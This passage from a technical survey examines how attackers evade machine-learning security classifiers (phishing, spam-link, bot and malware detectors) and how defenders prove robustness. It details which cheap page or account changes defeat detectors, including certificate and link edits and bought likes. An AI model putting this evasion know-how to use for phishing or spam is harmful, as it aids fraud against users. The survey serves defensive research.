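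With domain names, aiming for a feature vector worked worse than using the classifier's error. The thorough search's success rate fell from 85 to 56 percent and its average time rose from 0.4 to 23 seconds, probably because some of the target vectors didn't match any real name.

The toolkit guarantees only that its results meet the user's definition of validity. The seven mortgage fields include the applicant's age, race and gender, which an honest applicant can't change, so the high success rates there are stronger evidence that the classifiers are sensitive to those fields than that anyone could exploit them. The limit of three edits to a domain name is equally artificial, because a botnet operator can register any free name.

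Eykholt and colleagues also compared two kinds of adversarial training on the domain-name classifier. Without either, it classified 92 percent of ordinary names and 19 percent of attacked names correctly. Training on altered feature vectors raised accuracy on attacked names to 29 percent but lowered accuracy on ordinary names to 82 percent. Training on altered names raised accuracy on attacked names to 45 percent and left accuracy on ordinary names at 92 percent. They conclude that the training examples should be real objects rather than feature vectors. SecSVM is a partial exception, since it caught 98.3 percent of the rewritten attacks in the real-request data without having trained on any. On the generated data, it caught only 58.7 percent until Floris and colleagues trained it on rewritten queries.

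## Phishing features: which changes are possible and what they cost

Many phishing detectors classify a feature vector, which a program called a feature extractor computes from the URL and the page behind it. Researchers often attack such a detector by changing the numbers in the vector directly, which is quick and requires no phishing pages. But a phisher can use the altered vector only if a page with those numbers can exist and is cheap enough to build.

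### Numbers that depend on each other

Suppose a detector puts each URL into canonical form and records its length, its number of dots, and whether its host is an IPv4 address (1 for yes, 0 for no). The URL `http://192.0.2.7/signin` then has the features (23, 3, 1). An IPv4 address in canonical form contains three dots, so no URL has the features (23, 1, 1). No URL has the features (10, 3, 1) either, because the shortest `http` URL with an IPv4 host has 15 characters.

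Other changes to a single feature are possible. `http://192.0.2.7/sig.in` has the features (23, 4, 1), and `http://a.b.example.com/` has the features (23, 3, 0). The phisher can add the dot in `sig.in` for free but has to register a domain to replace the numerical address.

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) gives 14 relations of this kind for one set of URL features. Seven are inequalities, such as the rule that the host name can't be longer than the URL. The other seven have the form "if a is above zero, so is b". *FENCE* (2019), an attack on a classifier of malicious domains, handles such dependencies by changing one feature and recalculating any others that depend on it. For example, if it raises the total number of connections to a domain, it also updates the average number per visitor.

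### Learning the rules from examples

Writing these rules by hand requires expert knowledge. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) instead learn them from data, using an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each rule that an example breaks.

With only two yes-or-no features, a numerical host and at least three dots, there are four candidate rules:

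| Candidate rule | Example that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The host is numerical, or there are at least three dots | `http://example.com/` |
| The host is numerical, or there are fewer than three dots | `http://a.b.example.com/` |
| The host is not numerical, or there are fewer than three dots | `http://192.0.2.7/signin` |
| The host is not numerical, or there are at least three dots | None |

The remaining rule correctly states that a URL with a numerical host has at least three dots.

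The algorithm also keeps a false rule if the data contains no counterexample. A phisher could then build a page that the researchers would wrongly count as impossible. Sheatsley and colleagues reduced this risk by using the least restrictive rules that their method can learn. Rules learned from the training part of their phishing data rejected only 0.45 percent of the test examples, but these were ordinary pages, and an attacker has a reason to build unusual ones.

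The phishing data covered 10,000 pages, half of them phishing, with 10 features each. Sheatsley and colleagues attacked a neural network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which doesn't enforce the rules for valid inputs. They then used a solver to repair any invalid result by changing up to a fifth of the features. They couldn't check whether a page still worked, so they required each feature to stay within the range observed for its class.

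On this dataset and one of network intrusions, up to 82 percent of the examples PGD produced broke the rules. Enforcing the rules increased accuracy under attack by up to 34 percent without any change to the model, with the largest gain on the phishing data. Some of the repaired examples no longer fooled the model. When the solver could not repair an example, Sheatsley and colleagues counted it as correctly classified. This happened with about 40 percent of PGD's phishing examples, so it could account for much of the gain.

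When a repair fails, the phisher may still have had a valid alternative. The solver could nearly always repair examples from Sheatsley and colleagues' own attack, which changes one feature at a time. The 34 percent is therefore better evidence that PGD is a poor attack on this kind of data than that the rules protect the model.

### Where the attacker makes the change

Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2024), in *Multi-SpacePhish*, argue that even impossible feature vectors can be a real threat, because an attacker might break into the detector. They divide what they call the *evasion space* into three parts:

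| Place of the change | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| The website | Control of their own page | Change the URL or the page, which the detector then processes as usual |
| Preprocessing | Write access to the feature extractor | Make a 40-character URL count as 20 characters, provided the features stay consistent |
| The model's input | Write access after the consistency checks | Set any value, including a URL length of zero |

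An attacker who can write feature values directly doesn't have to find a page that produces them, and so avoids the inverse feature-mapping problem. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a compromised device that runs an open-source detector. They conclude that this makes earlier attacks on feature vectors realistic, though they require more resources from the attacker. But an attacker with that much access could probably also change the detector's verdict directly, without fooling the model. Most phishers can change only their own website, which also takes by far the fewest resources.

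Yuan and colleagues tested 18 detectors, one for each combination of two datasets, three learning algorithms and three sets of features (35 from the URL, 22 from the page, or all 57). In the attack that takes the least effort, the phisher has a rough idea of two of the features but can't query the detector. The phisher replaces the URL with a short link, such as one from bit.ly. On one dataset, the phisher also adds 50 invisible links to the page, and on the other, rewrites the existing links so that the feature extractor doesn't count them.

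Of the detectors that used all 57 features, the simplest, a logistic regression, caught 86 percent of the phishing pages in the first dataset before this attack and 36 percent after it. The neural network and the random forest fell from nearly 95 percent to about 80. On the second dataset, the logistic regression again did badly, the neural network got slightly worse, and the random forest showed no significant change. Yuan and colleagues say the attack can evade five of the six detectors, meaning only that their detection rates fell by a statistically significant amount.

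Shortening links can also make phishing easier to detect. On the first dataset, it raised detection from 56 to about 84 percent for a random forest that used only URL features, probably because one of those features records whether a link comes from a shortening service. Shortening has no effect on the length feature when a URL already has fewer than 53 characters, because the extractor marks all such URLs as harmless. The phishing link that Yuan and colleagues use as an illustration has 52.

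Changes to the model's input defeated most of the detectors that used all the features. Changes during preprocessing usually did more damage than changes to the website, though in some cases the effects were similar. Yuan and colleagues take this similarity as evidence that carefully chosen feature changes can stand in for changes to the website. They chose the feature changes by working out how a short link would affect other features, such as by making the page's own files appear to come from another site. Combining changes in several places could lower detection from 95 percent to zero.

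### Finding the cheapest evasion

If the attacker can change only the website, a natural measure of robustness is the price of the cheapest change that works. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, calculate it by searching the same kind of graph as Eykholt and colleagues' toolkit, with inputs as nodes and permitted changes as links, but with a price on each link. Let C(x, x′) be the total price of the cheapest path from x to x′. The *minimal evasion cost* of x is then

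c*(x) = min { C(x, x′) : the classifier passes x′ }

Checking every path would take too long in a large graph, so Kulynych and colleagues use a method called A* search. For each input v that the search has reached, let g(v) be the price paid so far and h(v) an estimate of the price still to pay. The search always continues from the input with the lowest g(v) + h(v), and stops when that input is one the classifier passes. (A table in the paper adds only the price of the latest change to the estimate, but the guarantee needs the price of the whole path.)

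The search is guaranteed to return the lowest-cost evasion if h never overestimates the remaining cost. Until the search finishes, the queue always contains an input on the lowest-cost path. That input's cost so far plus h is at most c*, so the search continues from it before accepting any evasion that costs more than c*.

Suppose a classifier flags any URL with a score above 0, and a phishing link with a numerical host and the word `signin` in its path scores 6. The phisher has three options:

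- Removing `signin` costs $1 and lowers the score by 2.
- Replacing the numerical host with a new domain costs $12 and lowers the score by 4.
- Replacing it with an old domain that has a good reputation costs $20 and lowers the score by 7.

Removing the word has the best rate, at 2 points per dollar. A link with a score of s therefore needs at least s/2 more dollars, which gives an estimate that is never too high. The graph has five nodes (an old domain without `signin` would only cost more than one with it, so it can be left out):

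| Node | Score | Paid, g | Estimate, h | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: numerical host, `signin` | 6 | $0 | $3 | $3 |
| B: numerical host, no `signin` | 4 | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| C: new domain, `signin` | 2 | $12 | $1 | $13 |
| D: old domain, `signin` | −1 | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| E: new domain, no `signin` | 0 | $13 | $0 | $13 |

From A, the search reaches B, C and D. D already passes the classifier, but B has the lowest sum, so the search continues from B and reaches E for $13. C has the same sum as E, so it can't lead to anything cheaper. The minimal evasion cost is therefore $13.

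If the estimates for B and C had been $20 each, their sums would have been $21 and $32. The search would then have stopped at D and reported $20, which is too high.

For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w · x + b, a similar estimate is available for every input. If the price is the total amount by which the features change, then

h(x) = |f(x)| / max |wᵢ|

because one unit of change can't move the score by more than the largest weight. A completed search provides both an attack and a certificate, since it finds an evasion at price c* and proves that nothing in the graph is cheaper. The certificate doesn't cover changes that the graph leaves out.

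### What it costs to disguise a Twitter bot

Kulynych and colleagues tried the method on a linear classifier that identifies automated Twitter accounts with 88 percent accuracy. They divided the values of each numerical feature, such as the number of tweets, into 20 ranges. Each change moves a feature to the next range or switches the use of a posting app on or off.

For the 41 test accounts that the classifier flagged as bots, the fewest changes needed to evade detection averaged 2.2. Making the classifier at least 75 percent confident that the account was human took a minimum of 3.9 changes on average. The usual robustness measure, which also allows fractions of a change, gave minimums up to 26 times lower for evasion and up to 486 times lower for 75 percent confidence. Ignoring which inputs are possible can therefore make a classifier look much less robust than it is.

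They then used real prices of about $2 for a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet. The attacker could only increase four features that such services sell. Under these limits, 70 percent of the accounts could evade the classifier, at an average cost of $35.70 and a maximum of $281.60. Only 19 percent could reach the harder goal.

These amounts are lower bounds and may be far too low. One feature is the average number of likes per tweet. The calculation includes the price of only one like for each increase of one in that average, but an account with 1,000 tweets would need 1,000 new likes. Posting more tweets would also lower the average unless people liked the new ones, but in the graph the two features are independent.

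The guarantee is also harder to get for non-linear classifiers, because an estimate that is never too high takes much more computation. For one such classifier, Kulynych and colleagues used an approximation that could overestimate. A* still found the lowest-cost evasion every time, which they confirmed by running a search with no estimate. But the approximation took so long to compute that basic A* was no faster than the search without it.

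Another experiment disguised encrypted web traffic from a program that guesses which sites a person visits. A greedy search fooled the program every time by adding 12 dummy packets on average. The experiment had no safe estimate, so fewer packets might have been enough.

### Three cheap features decide the outcome

In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to phishing pages. They use a public dataset of 11,055 websites with 30 features, each of which rates one aspect of the site as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The attacker can only move features towards legitimate. They score each change by the time it takes, with one unit for up to a day and four for several weeks.

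| Kind of feature | Examples | Suspicious to neutral | Suspicious to legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | The page's links, its form, its security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Partly tied to the domain | Length of registration, presence in Google's index | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Age of the domain, traffic, DNS record | 4 | 8 |

Allagan and colleagues also tried a stricter version in which the attacker can't make infrastructure features fully legitimate. They searched without estimates, up to a budget of 18. This can be slower, but it finds the lowest-cost evasion within that budget for any classifier.

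They trained four common kinds of classifier, which were 93 to 97 percent accurate on ordinary data. For 300 phishing pages that all four had caught, the median evasion cost was 2 for every classifier, which is the cost of making one surface feature fully legitimate. With the original costs, more than 80 percent of the changes in the lowest-cost evasions affected just three features. For one of the classifiers, these were the links on the page, the certificate and where the form sends its data.

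Removing most of the low-cost features didn't help. With a set of eight mostly infrastructure-based features that included the certificate, the median evasion cost was also 2, and nearly every lowest-cost evasion started with the certificate. Accuracy on ordinary data fell to between 87 and 90 percent. The stricter costs made evasion impossible for 17 to 19 percent of pages with three of the classifiers, but logistic regression remained vulnerable on every page. Where evasion was impossible, the page's certificate already counted as legitimate, so the attacker could gain nothing by improving it.

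The median cost of 2 depends largely on the cost assumed for each change. When Allagan and colleagues doubled the cost of surface changes, the median doubled too. The more informative result is that one or two surface changes were usually enough to evade the classifier, whichever one they used.

They also prove that if a given share of pages can evade a classifier through a single change at the lowest cost, at least that share has a minimal evasion cost no higher than that. This follows directly from the definition of minimal evasion cost. They infer that a different classifier can't help unless the features or costs change. But the share depends on the classifier. For example, changing a page's certificate wouldn't affect a classifier that ignored certificates.

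Allagan and colleagues describe their attacker as weaker than a real phisher, who could also add harmless-looking content or exploit flaws in the feature extractor, so their costs are, if anything, too high. However, they let the attacker change each feature separately and don't check that a page with the resulting values could exist. Yuan and colleagues' short links changed URL and page features together, so some of the low-cost evasions Allagan and colleagues found may be impossible or have side effects. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) notes a similar gap in an earlier attack, which replaced three-valued phishing features at random and never turned the results back into pages.

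### Small shifts in every feature

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, use neither prices nor rules about valid inputs. They trained a small neural network on 30 phishing features, which they had rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. They then attacked it with the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which shifts every feature at once by the same amount ε in the direction that increases the model's error L:

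x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Accuracy fell from 91 percent to 30 percent at ε = 0.3. Adversarial training with FGSM examples made the model more robust on average over the tested range of ε, but lowered its ordinary accuracy to 89 percent.

A phisher couldn't achieve the drop to 30 percent this way. If a yes-or-no feature is true of half the pages, its standard deviation is 0.5, and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations turns 1 into 0.85, a value no page has. The accuracy figure also includes legitimate pages that the attack pushed towards the phishing class, which a phisher has no reason to do.

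PGD, normally the stronger attack, lowered accuracy to only about 72 percent. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to the way PGD keeps its changes within the limit. A simpler explanation is that they ran it for 10 steps of 0.01, so it could shift a feature by at most 0.1 even when the limit was 0.3. The result therefore doesn't show that the model resists PGD.

Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that an attacker may not be able to change every feature independently, but argue that their tests give a realistic upper bound on what an attacker can do. The bound would hold only if the tests included every change a phisher can make, and they leave out most large ones. In Allagan and colleagues' data, making a suspicious certificate fully legitimate moves that feature by at least two standard deviations, more than six times the largest shift that Rajhans and Khawarey allow. Their experiment can identify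 which features the model is most sensitive to, which helps a defender decide what to examine. It can't be used to estimate how many phishing pages would get through, because it includes changes that no phisher can make and excludes some of the easiest ones.

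## Twitter spam links: properties proved for every input

A measurement of the effort needed to evade a classifier on 300 phishing pages applies only to those pages. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) train classifiers to satisfy stated properties on every possible input, and prove that the classifiers satisfy them. They prefer global robustness to local robustness because attackers keep changing their behaviour.

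The largest experiment is on links that spammers post on Twitter. Such a link sends the visitor through a chain of redirecting addresses to a landing page with a scam or malware. The dataset has 422,672 samples with 25 features each. Four features describe the tweet and its author: the number of mentions, the number of hashtags, the number of tweets from the account, and the percentage of those tweets that contain a link. The other 21 describe the redirections, such as the length of the chain and the size of the network of chains connected to it.

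### Five properties

The classifier computes a score F(x) from the feature vector x and flags the link if the score is at least 0. A function g converts the score into a probability that the link is spam. If g is the usual sigmoid function, 98 percent confidence corresponds to a score of about 3.9. Each property must hold for every pair of feature vectors x and x′.

*Monotonicity* means that raising a chosen feature j never lowers the score:

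if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and all other features are equal, then F(x) ≤ F(x′)

Chen and colleagues require the score to be monotonic in seven features that measure how heavily a link's chain reuses servers and redirectors. Spammers reuse them to save money, so high values are suspicious, and raising one of these features alone can never lower the score. A spammer has to lower the feature instead, which can mean paying for more servers. The direction is reversed for a Twitter account's follower count. Gaining followers may never raise the score, so a spammer who wants a lower score has to buy followers.

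*Stability* limits the influence of a single feature:

if x and x′ differ only in feature j, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c

This property is meant for features that a spammer can cheaply set to any value. If a link's score is at least c, the spammer cannot evade detection by changing only one of these features.

*High confidence* protects links that the classifier is already sure about:

if x and x′ differ only in cheap features and g(F(x)) ≥ 0.98, then F(x′) ≥ 0

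A spammer can't get such a link past the classifier by changing only the features that are easy to manipulate. These features can still determine the classification of less certain links, where they improve accuracy.

*Redundancy* divides the cheap features into groups J₁ to J_M:

if x and x′ differ only in these groups, at least one group is unchanged, and g(F(x)) ≥ 0.98, then F(x′) ≥ 0

To evade a confident verdict, the spammer therefore has to change something in every group. Rewriting everything in one group isn't enough.

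*Small neighbourhood* concerns small changes to many features at once:

if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εσᵢ for every feature i, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ cε

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i. The property limits the effect of attacks like Rajhans and Khawarey's, which shift every feature slightly.

Chen and colleagues chose loose limits for spam links. Stability allows the score to change by up to 8, and small neighbourhood by up to 15. A link flagged with 98 percent confidence has a score of about 3.9, so either change could take it well below zero, where it would no longer be flagged. Stability guarantees that a link stays flagged after a change to one feature that is easy for an attacker to alter only if the classifier is at least 99.97 percent confident.

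A classifier that gives every input the same score would satisfy all five properties. A proof is therefore useful only if the classifier also detects spam well.

### Which features are cheap to change

Chen and colleagues call a feature cheap if changing it takes no significant time, effort or money. They class the four tweet features as cheap. They treat all 21 redirection features as expensive because criminals buy and resell traffic through redirection chains, so a single spammer doesn't control the whole network.

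Three of the same researchers had earlier graded the same 25 features in more detail. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) rated the cost of raising each feature and the cost of lowering it as negligible, low, medium or high. Only three features had a high cost in either direction. One is the geographical distance the chain covers. The other two measure how the spammer spreads landing pages over servers, and changing them means renting more "bulletproof" hosting, which tolerates criminal customers.

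By those grades, 13 of the 21 redirection features have a low or negligible cost in both directions. One is the length of the chain, which a spammer can shorten with some loss of flexibility. Mentions and hashtags received the same two grades. If the 2019 grades are right, the 2021 proofs about low-cost features leave out 13 features that a spammer could change about as easily as the ones they include.

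The researchers assigned both sets of grades by judgement. For a second dataset, of Twitter spam accounts, Chen and colleagues checked some of their assumptions against prices in 6,125 posts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those with longer names. They therefore treated name length as cheap to change only for names of five or more characters.

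### Finding a violation and training it away

A computer can check infinitely many inputs only if the classifier has a suitable form. Chen and colleagues use a *logic ensemble*, a list of rules that each add a number to the score when their conditions hold. They illustrate it with a detector of cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The detector has two features: whether the site uses WebAssembly, a format for running fast code in a browser, and how many web workers, or background threads, it starts. One of its rules is:

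if WebAssembly < 0.5 and web workers < 1.5, add −1.99

This rule applies to sites that don't use WebAssembly and have at most one web worker. An ordinary decision tree can be written as a logic ensemble with one rule for each leaf. Every condition is either true or false, and the score depends only on which conditions are true, so the infinitely many possible inputs fall into a finite number of cases.

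Suppose that more web workers must never lower the score. Training then repeats four steps:

1. A solver searches for a pair of inputs that violates the property. It works on an integer program, a set of linear constraints whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Here each unknown is 0 or 1 and records whether a condition or rule holds, once for x and once for x′. Some constraints keep the answers consistent, since a number below 2 must also be below 5. Others require the pair to violate the property. In the example, the solver finds that a site with WebAssembly and one web worker scores higher than a site with WebAssembly and three.
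2. The program turns this pair into a constraint on the rules. The first site's score is R₁, the number added by the one rule that applies to it, and the second site's score is R₂. The new constraint is R₁ ≤ R₂, which also covers every other pair of sites to which the same two rules apply.
3. The program retrains the classifier under all the constraints collected so far. Rules switch on and off abruptly, which prevents gradient training, so the program temporarily replaces each condition with a steep but smooth curve. After a gradient update, it moves the weights to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints.
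4. The program restores the exact rules and searches again. If the solver proves that no violating pair exists, the property holds for every input.

In the cryptojacking example, the second search finds no violation, but other cases need more rounds. In a toy detector of spam accounts, changing the share of tweets with links from 0.9 to 0.223 changed the score of an account with 2,000 followers by 1.31, above the limit of 1. After one round of retraining, the classifier still wasn't stable.

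The program builds a full classifier one tree at a time and repairs it after adding each tree. The spam-link classifiers have ten trees. Searching for violations takes most of the time, so Chen and colleagues use shortcuts. For the high-confidence property, they train the first six trees without any features that an attacker can easily change, which guarantees the property up to that point. The median training time for spam links was still three days, compared with about a minute for an ordinary tree ensemble.

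### What the proofs cost in detection

The baseline is XGBoost, a standard program for training tree ensembles that has a built-in option for monotonicity. Each logic ensemble in the table was trained for one property.

| Spam-link classifier | Spam caught | Harmless links flagged |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| XGBoost with monotonicity | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| Logic ensemble, monotonicity | 96.3% | 3.5% |
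| Logic ensemble, stability | 92.9% | 3.3% |
| Logic ensemble, high confidence | 97.6% | 5.4% |
| Logic ensemble, small neighbourhood | 97.1% | 2.8% |

The high-confidence model would flag 5,400 of every 100,000 harmless links, compared with 1,500 for the baseline, although Chen and colleagues call the loss in performance moderate. For monotonicity alone, XGBoost's built-in option is better on both measures and much faster. The new method is more useful for the other properties, which earlier methods couldn't guarantee.

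The high-confidence model shows the benefit of constraining cheap features instead of discarding them. A tree ensemble of the same size that used only expensive features caught less spam, 79.9 percent. Chen and colleagues don't give its false-alarm rate, but it was also worse than the high-confidence model at ranking spam above harmless links.

However, the proof for this model covers a change to only one feature at a time, among those that spammers can easily change. A spammer who posts ten tweets without links changes two of these features, because the account's tweet count rises and its percentage of tweets with links falls, so the proof doesn't cover this case. The redundancy property would address some combined changes, but Chen and colleagues didn't specify it for spam links. They also report no spam-link model trained for all the other properties together.

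They also don't report how many spam links reach 98 percent confidence. A guarantee that applies only above a confidence threshold can end up covering no inputs. In an experiment in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025), when larger changes were allowed, global robustness on one dataset required more confidence than any valid input could reach.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues used adversarial training to train neural networks on local versions of the properties. An attack found counterexamples for each network on the spam-link data. Some of the violating pairs may include links that can't exist, but the result confirms that training for local robustness didn't produce the global properties.

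The strictest test used the spam-account data, which has 40,000 accounts and 15 features. A logic ensemble with all five properties caught 81.6 percent of spam accounts, while XGBoost caught 87.0 percent, so the ensemble missed about 40 percent more of them. Its false-alarm rate was 2.4 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for XGBoost. The five-property ensemble still ranked accounts slightly better than the logic ensemble trained for monotonicity alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the order in which they introduced features and properties during training, so part of the lost accuracy comes from the training procedure rather than the properties.

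### Impossible links and side effects

The proofs also cover feature vectors that no link could have. For example, a chain can't contain more different domain endings than domains, but the integer program has no constraints relating features in this way. The proofs are still sound, but retraining may reduce accuracy to remove violations that could never occur. Chen and colleagues don't measure how much accuracy they would regain by excluding impossible vectors. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), an earthquake study, excludes some of them by limiting the solver's search to physically possible ranges.

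Side effects are a more serious problem, because they can put a real attack outside what the proof covers. A spammer who adds a new redirecting server to a chain enlarges the connected network, which can't lower the score by itself. But the new server also lengthens the chain, and the monotonicity requirement doesn't apply to chain length. It may also lower the average number of links pointing to each address in the chain, because nobody else uses it. The score can therefore fall even though the classifier has every monotonicity property that Chen and colleagues required.

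Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that an attacker can't turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one if the attacker's available changes never lower any feature and the classifier is monotonic in all of them. Averages and proportions usually fail the first condition, because adding material can lower them.

In their experiments on Windows malware, a monotonic neural network using 40 features chosen to be hard for an attacker to lower withstood all eight attacks on every file tested. With a standard set of several thousand features, which includes proportions, a monotonic network withstood them on only 71.5 percent of files, compared with 82.0 percent for an ordinary network. But the monotonic network with 40 features was poor at detecting malware. The probability that it scored a random malicious file above a random harmless one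 was 69.0 percent, compared with 89.9 percent for an ordinary network with the same features.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one by processing its features differently. Monotonicity therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the right features can be found. They add that the guarantee holds only while the defender's analysis of attackers' abilities stays up to date. Chen and colleagues' list of features that are cheap for spammers to change must stay up to date too. If spammers gain control of their redirection chains, the proofs will still be correct but won't cover the new changes spammers can make.

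### Later work on global guarantees

Proving global properties is harder for neural networks than for short lists of rules. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), tools for local robustness can handle thousands of neurons, while earlier tools for global robustness above a confidence threshold could handle at most tens of neurons. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that checking whether a trained network is monotonic is exactly as hard as certifying its robustness.

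A sum of monotonic trees is itself monotonic, so a tree ensemble can be proved monotonic by checking each tree separately. The earthquake study checked 100 trees this way, each in under a second, whereas checking the whole ensemble at once took 480 seconds. Chen and colleagues used the same idea to speed up training. Checking trees separately can't prove monotonicity for an ensemble in which one tree isn't monotonic but the others compensate.

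Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, avoid the search by building monotonicity into the classifier. Their detector, MalSets, reads an Android app as a set of strings, such as the permissions it requests. It converts each string into a list of numbers, takes the largest value in each position across all the strings, and adds these maxima with weights that can't be negative. A new string can raise a maximum but never lower it. If S is the app's original set of strings and o is any set that the attacker adds, then

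F(S ∪ o) ≥ F(S)

This inequality also covers the side effects of an addition, so they can't help the attacker as long as the original strings remain. None of five attacks evaded MalSets, even when the attacker knew the whole model and could insert up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. Against the same design without the restriction on its final weights, the strongest attack succeeded 96.5 percent of the time.

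The restriction lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 48.1 to 38.4 percent on ordinary data, because harmless content can no longer count in an app's favour, even when it is genuine. The drop is considerably smaller than with an earlier monotonic detector, which scored 23.9 percent on the same data. But Herzog and colleagues leave out attacks that remove or disguise malicious features. This could limit the approach's use against spam links, because a spammer can remove a redirector as well as add one.

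## PDF malware: distance measured on the parse tree

An attacker who hides malware in a PDF can both add and remove parts of the file, so a guarantee about additions alone isn't enough. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trains classifiers with separate guarantees for each kind of change.

### From bytes to a tree

A PDF consists mostly of numbered objects. Many are dictionaries, which pair keys with values, and a value can refer to another object (`2 0 R` refers to object 2). The end of the file identifies the root object, and a PDF reader follows the references from there. These references form a network, and keeping only the shortest path from the root to each object turns it into a tree. In a typical malicious file, the root has an `/OpenAction` key, which specifies what the PDF reader does when it opens the file, and a `/JS` key below it leads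 to a script containing the exploit.

Counting changed bytes is a poor way to compare PDF files. An attacker who copies in a hundred pages from a harmless report adds many thousands of bytes but changes the parse tree only below `/Pages`. Changing the `2` in `2 0 R` to a `9` alters one byte, but the reference may then point to a missing object, which would stop the script from running.

One alternative is the tree edit distance, which *Faster Algorithms for Bounded Tree Edit Distance* (2021) defines as the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings that turn one tree into another. This would still count every added page, although copying a hundred pages is hardly more work than copying one. Chen and colleagues instead use a *subtree distance*, which counts how many branches directly below the root differ, whatever their size. If Tᵢ(x) is branch i of file x, or nothing if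 the file lacks that branch, then

d(x, x′) = the number of branches i for which Tᵢ(x) ≠ Tᵢ(x′)

Their data has 42 possible branches. (The formula in the paper would count an altered branch twice, once in its old form and once in its new one, but the paper's examples count it once.)

### The files at distance one

Suppose that a PDF can have only three branches, each with at most one child, and that a malicious file has this tree:

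- Root
  - `/Pages`
    - `/Kids`
  - `/OpenAction`
    - `/JS`

The third possible branch, `/Metadata` with the child `/Length`, is missing. The classifier uses one yes-or-no feature for each path, in the order Pages, Kids, OpenAction, JS, Metadata, Length, so this file has the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). There are two ways to change each branch, which gives six files at distance one:

| Change | Kind | Feature vector |
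|---|---|---|
| Remove `/Kids` | Deletion | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Remove all of `/Pages` | Deletion | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Remove `/JS` | Deletion | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Remove all of `/OpenAction` | Deletion | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Add `/Metadata` alone | Insertion | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) |
| Add `/Metadata` with `/Length` | Insertion | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |

Chen and colleagues define five properties, all of which require a malicious file to stay flagged after certain edits. Two cover any deletion, within one branch and within two, and three cover any insertion, within one branch, within 41 and within all 42. The deletion properties include files that have lost their exploit, such as the two without `/JS`. Chen and colleagues accept flagging these files as long as the classifier doesn't flag many more genuine documents.

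The properties also leave out some changes. Replacing one child of `/OpenAction` with another has distance one, but it combines a deletion and an insertion, and separate proofs for deletions and insertions don't cover the combination.

### Bounds on the feature vector

Real branches are too large to check file by file. The `/Pages` branch alone has 1,195 of the 3,514 features, which allows 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations. Interval bounds cover all of them in one calculation by giving each feature a range instead of a single value.

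In the small example, when an insertion is made below `/Metadata`, the last two features can take any value from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. As in the spam-link proofs, these ranges also include impossible vectors, such as (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1), which has `/Length` but no `/Metadata` above it.

Suppose the classifier flags a file when this score is above 0:

f = 3 × JS − Metadata − Length − 0.5

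The original file scores 2.5. Insertions below `/Metadata` can lower the score only to 0.5, so the classifier still flags the file after any such insertions. Deletions below `/OpenAction` can lower the score to −0.5, so the deletion property fails, although the only files that evade detection contain no script.

In a neural network, the same calculation is repeated through several layers, and the resulting range can be wider than the true one. Chen and colleagues use a refined version that tracks which intermediate values depend on the same inputs. They train the network to reduce the sum of the ordinary error on each file and the largest error that the bounds allow, so that it learns to be provably robust as well as accurate.

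### What the proofs cover

Chen and colleagues define *verified robust accuracy* as the share of malicious test files proved robust, which is a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Estimated robust accuracy* is the share still detected under a particular attack, which is an upper bound. The table gives verified robust accuracy, in percent, for 3,416 malicious files.

| Classifier | Harmless files flagged | Deletion, one branch | Deletion, two branches | Insertion, one branch | Insertion, all branches |
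|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07 | 90.25 | 49.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training on one-branch changes | 0.15 | 98.51 | 87.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 1.78 | 7.67 | 0 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| Verified training, one-branch changes | 0.56 | 99.68 | 85.28 | 91.86 | 0 |
| Verified training, one-branch changes and all insertions | 1.89 | 99.03 | 58.58 | 99.00 | 88.99 |

The paper's main result is for the fourth classifier, the one-branch model, which has an accuracy of 99.74 percent and an average verified robust accuracy of 92.27 percent over the three properties where that figure is not zero. The share of files with proofs for all three properties must be lower, between about 77 and 85 percent. The model has no proofs for insertions across all branches, which an attacker can easily make by copying parts of harmless documents.

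The false-alarm rate of 0.56 percent is low, but it amounts to 15 false alarms on the 2,698 harmless test files, compared with 2 for the ordinary network.

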